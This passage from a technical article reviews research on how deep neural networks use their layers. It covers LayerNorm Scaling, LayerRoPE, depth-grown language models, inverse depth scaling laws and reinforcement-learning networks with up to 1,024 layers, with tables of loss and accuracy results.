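It is less clear whether the scaling makes late layers more useful. If a branch's output shrinks in proportion to its input, layer $l$ adds a variance of $1/l$ instead of 1, and the total after 32 layers is about 4.1 instead of 32. But the scaling shrinks the late branches more than it shrinks the stream, so the last layer's share of the total falls from 3.1 to 0.8 per cent, and late layers matter less, at least at the start of training.

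Independent measurements agree with this calculation. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, with and without the scaling. The scaling lowered the held-out loss from 2.18 to 2.16 in the smaller model but raised it from 1.96 to 1.97 in the larger. At both sizes, the scaled model's predictions settled at an earlier layer than the ordinary model's.

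In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) dispute that a growing stream is a fault. Their method multiplies what a block reads from the stream, and what it writes back, by trainable powers of the layer number. It also rotates the vector of gains slightly from layer to layer. LayerNorm Scaling corresponds to fixing the power for reading at −½ and leaving what the block writes unscaled. With trained powers, blocks in later layers read less but wrote more. The variance of the stream grew to between 4 and 100 times that of an ordinary model with 1.3 billion weights, yet the loss was lower. They estimate that an ordinary Pre-LN model would need 3.4 times as much computation to reach the same loss.

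An ordinary model can absorb gains of this kind into its weight matrices, so any improvement from them comes from easier training rather than from a larger set of functions the model can represent.

### Models grown during training

Kapl and colleagues also tested a way to change how a model uses its depth without changing its final architecture. They started with a few layers and repeatedly inserted copies of four middle layers until the model reached its full depth, which was 24 layers for the larger model. This method, called MIDAS, comes from earlier work. Their variant, LIDAS, copies the layers around the exact middle.

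| Training method | Loss, 360 million | Loss, 1.7 billion | Word problems (%) | Reasoning primitives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.18 | 1.96 | 13.8 | 34.8 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 2.16 | 1.97 | 11.0 | 44.4 |
| MIDAS | 2.18 | 1.97 | 16.1 | 40.9 |
| LIDAS | 2.16 | 1.96 | 18.6 | 47.3 |

The last two columns show the larger models' accuracies on mathematical word problems and simple synthetic reasoning tasks. On one of these tasks, the ordinary model reached roughly its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also harmed the grown models more than the ordinary model.

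The grown models use more of their depth and reason better, at the same loss. Kapl and colleagues think the greater depth use probably explains the better reasoning. The row for LayerNorm Scaling complicates this explanation, because that model used less of its depth than the ordinary one but still scored almost ten points higher on the reasoning primitives. It did worse on word problems, which fits the explanation better.

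### Loss against depth in recent models

If late layers do little, the loss should depend only weakly on depth. To measure this, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained Pre-LN models of the same width with 12 to 32 layers, tuning the learning rate at each depth. They then replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if the loss rose by more than 10 per cent. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

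| Layers | Weights (billions) | Perplexity | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 | 13.72 | 12 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 13.65 | 13 |
| 24 | 1.7 | 13.53 | 15 |
| 32 | 2.3 | 13.47 | 18 |

Twenty more layers lowered the loss by 0.018 and added six effective layers. (The paper's text gives a somewhat different share of effective layers from the one in this table, but that share also falls with depth.) Muhtar and colleagues found lower variance and better layer use with several kinds of sparsity, including those from stronger weight decay, longer texts and specialised feed-forward layers. The weight decay result counts somewhat against the idea that weight decay keeps late layers weak by limiting their size.

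*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the returns are so small. It fits about 200 results from the Chinchilla language models, treating the loss as a constant plus three terms that fall as powers of width, depth and amount of data. The depth term is proportional to $1/\ell^{\alpha}$, where $\ell$ is the number of layers. The fitted exponent $\alpha$ is 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

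Averaging would produce such a law, because if each layer supplies an independent noisy estimate of the same correction, the squared error of the average over $\ell$ layers falls as $1/\ell$. Layers that follow a smooth path in small steps could also produce it, but neighbouring layers should then change the residual stream in similar directions. In the language models that Liu and colleagues examined, the updates from neighbouring layers were only weakly related. They conclude that most middle layers behave like an ensemble, and attribute this to the residual architecture together with targets that no smooth process fits.

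If a network's layers act like estimates that are averaged together, deleting one layer is a poor test of whether the network needs its depth. Removing one of 50 averaged estimates raises the squared error by only 2 per cent, but training with 25 instead of 50 would double it.

For a fixed number of weights, a deeper network has to be narrower. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 Transformers with up to 7 billion weights and found that a 64-layer model with 6.38 billion weights had a loss 0.12 higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. The small difference in weights probably doesn't explain much of the gap. But because the deeper model is also narrower, it can't simply copy the shallower one. Its loss could therefore be higher because the lowest loss it can reach is higher, because it is harder to train, or both. By Fahim and Karim's fit, a model trained with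 100 times the computation should be about 4.8 times wider but only 1.7 times deeper.

Srivastava and Kanan removed this ambiguity by increasing the depth from 48 to 512 layers at a fixed width. The loss of ordinary Pre-LN models stopped improving after 256 layers and was worse at 512. With LayerNorm Scaling, the loss rose beyond 96 layers. The deeper models could have matched the shallower ones, by the nesting argument, and even the largest, with 111 million weights, was too small to overfit a collection as large as C4. The worse loss is therefore an optimisation gap, which shows that degradation also occurs in networks with shortcuts.

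The evidence of breakdown at large depths is stronger for LayerNorm Scaling than for ordinary Pre-LN. The 512-layer results come from one run per method at a shared learning rate. Srivastava and Kanan also searched for the best learning rate separately at each depth, and they list LayerNorm Scaling, but not ordinary Pre-LN, among the methods that still broke down. LayerRoPE kept improving with depth until almost 512 layers.

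### Reinforcement learning with up to 1,024 layers

Depth helps far more in some other settings. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals without demonstrations. An actor network chooses actions, and a critic network learns to recognise which future states belong to the same sequence of events as a given action. Such networks usually have two to five layers, but Wang and colleagues added shortcuts and layer normalisation and made them much deeper.

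Increasing depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance two- to fivefold in manipulation tasks and more than fiftyfold in tasks with a humanoid body. The gains often came in jumps. With 4 layers the humanoid threw itself towards the goal, with 16 it walked, and in one maze a 256-layer version learned to vault a wall. Performance in that maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although only the critic was that deep. The researchers kept the actor at 512 layers because the loss of a deeper actor exploded at the start of training.

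An 8-layer network with a width of 256 beat every 4-layer network tested, even those with widths up to 2,048.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a deeper network does better only because it explores more and so collects better data. They had one network gather all the experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. The deep network's advantage depends on good data but doesn't come only from collecting it. They attribute the advantage to the deep network's greater expressivity. The experiment can't establish that, since the shallow network might have weights that work well but that training doesn't find.

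The benefit is also specific to the method. Deeper networks brought no gain with standard temporal-difference algorithms, which learn from their own estimates of future reward, and little gain when they trained only on data recorded in advance.

### Why some layers do so little

Weak layers are an optimisation failure only if the same architecture has other weights with a lower loss. One test is to train the same architecture in two ways. At 1.7 billion parameters, growing the model produced weights that used more of the depth, but the loss was the same. Poor use of layers therefore did not measurably raise the loss at that size, though it may have hurt reasoning. Optimisation clearly fails at several hundred layers, where Srivastava and Kanan found that the loss rose with depth.

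Changing the training data or the loss while keeping the architecture fixed can show how the task affects a network's use of its layers. Csordás and colleagues trained Transformers with 244 million weights from scratch on mathematics problems. Unlike the pretrained Llama models, these used later layers for later steps of a calculation. They used more of their depth when the loss counted only the answers and not the wording of the questions, and their accuracy on longer multiplications and divisions then rose from 41 to 48 per cent. Fine-tuning a Llama model on such problems mostly did not have this effect. An ordinary Transformer can therefore learn to compute step by step across its layers, but training it to predict general text probably does little to encourage this.

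The position of the weak layers also depends on architecture, since moving the normalisation alone shifted them from the end of a model to the beginning. For language models of ordinary depth, the most plausible explanation is that long chains of computation help only a little with the training task, and that Pre-LN then concentrates the weak layers near the output. Shortcuts usually make these weak layers harmless, because a block with nothing useful to add can stay close to the identity.

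Layers classed as ineffective can still improve a model. Muhtar and colleagues trained a 32-layer model that has 18 effective layers and reached a perplexity of 13.47. Interpolating between their 16- and 24-layer models suggests that an 18-layer model would reach about 13.62. The other 14 layers therefore lower the loss by about 0.011, while adding roughly a billion weights.
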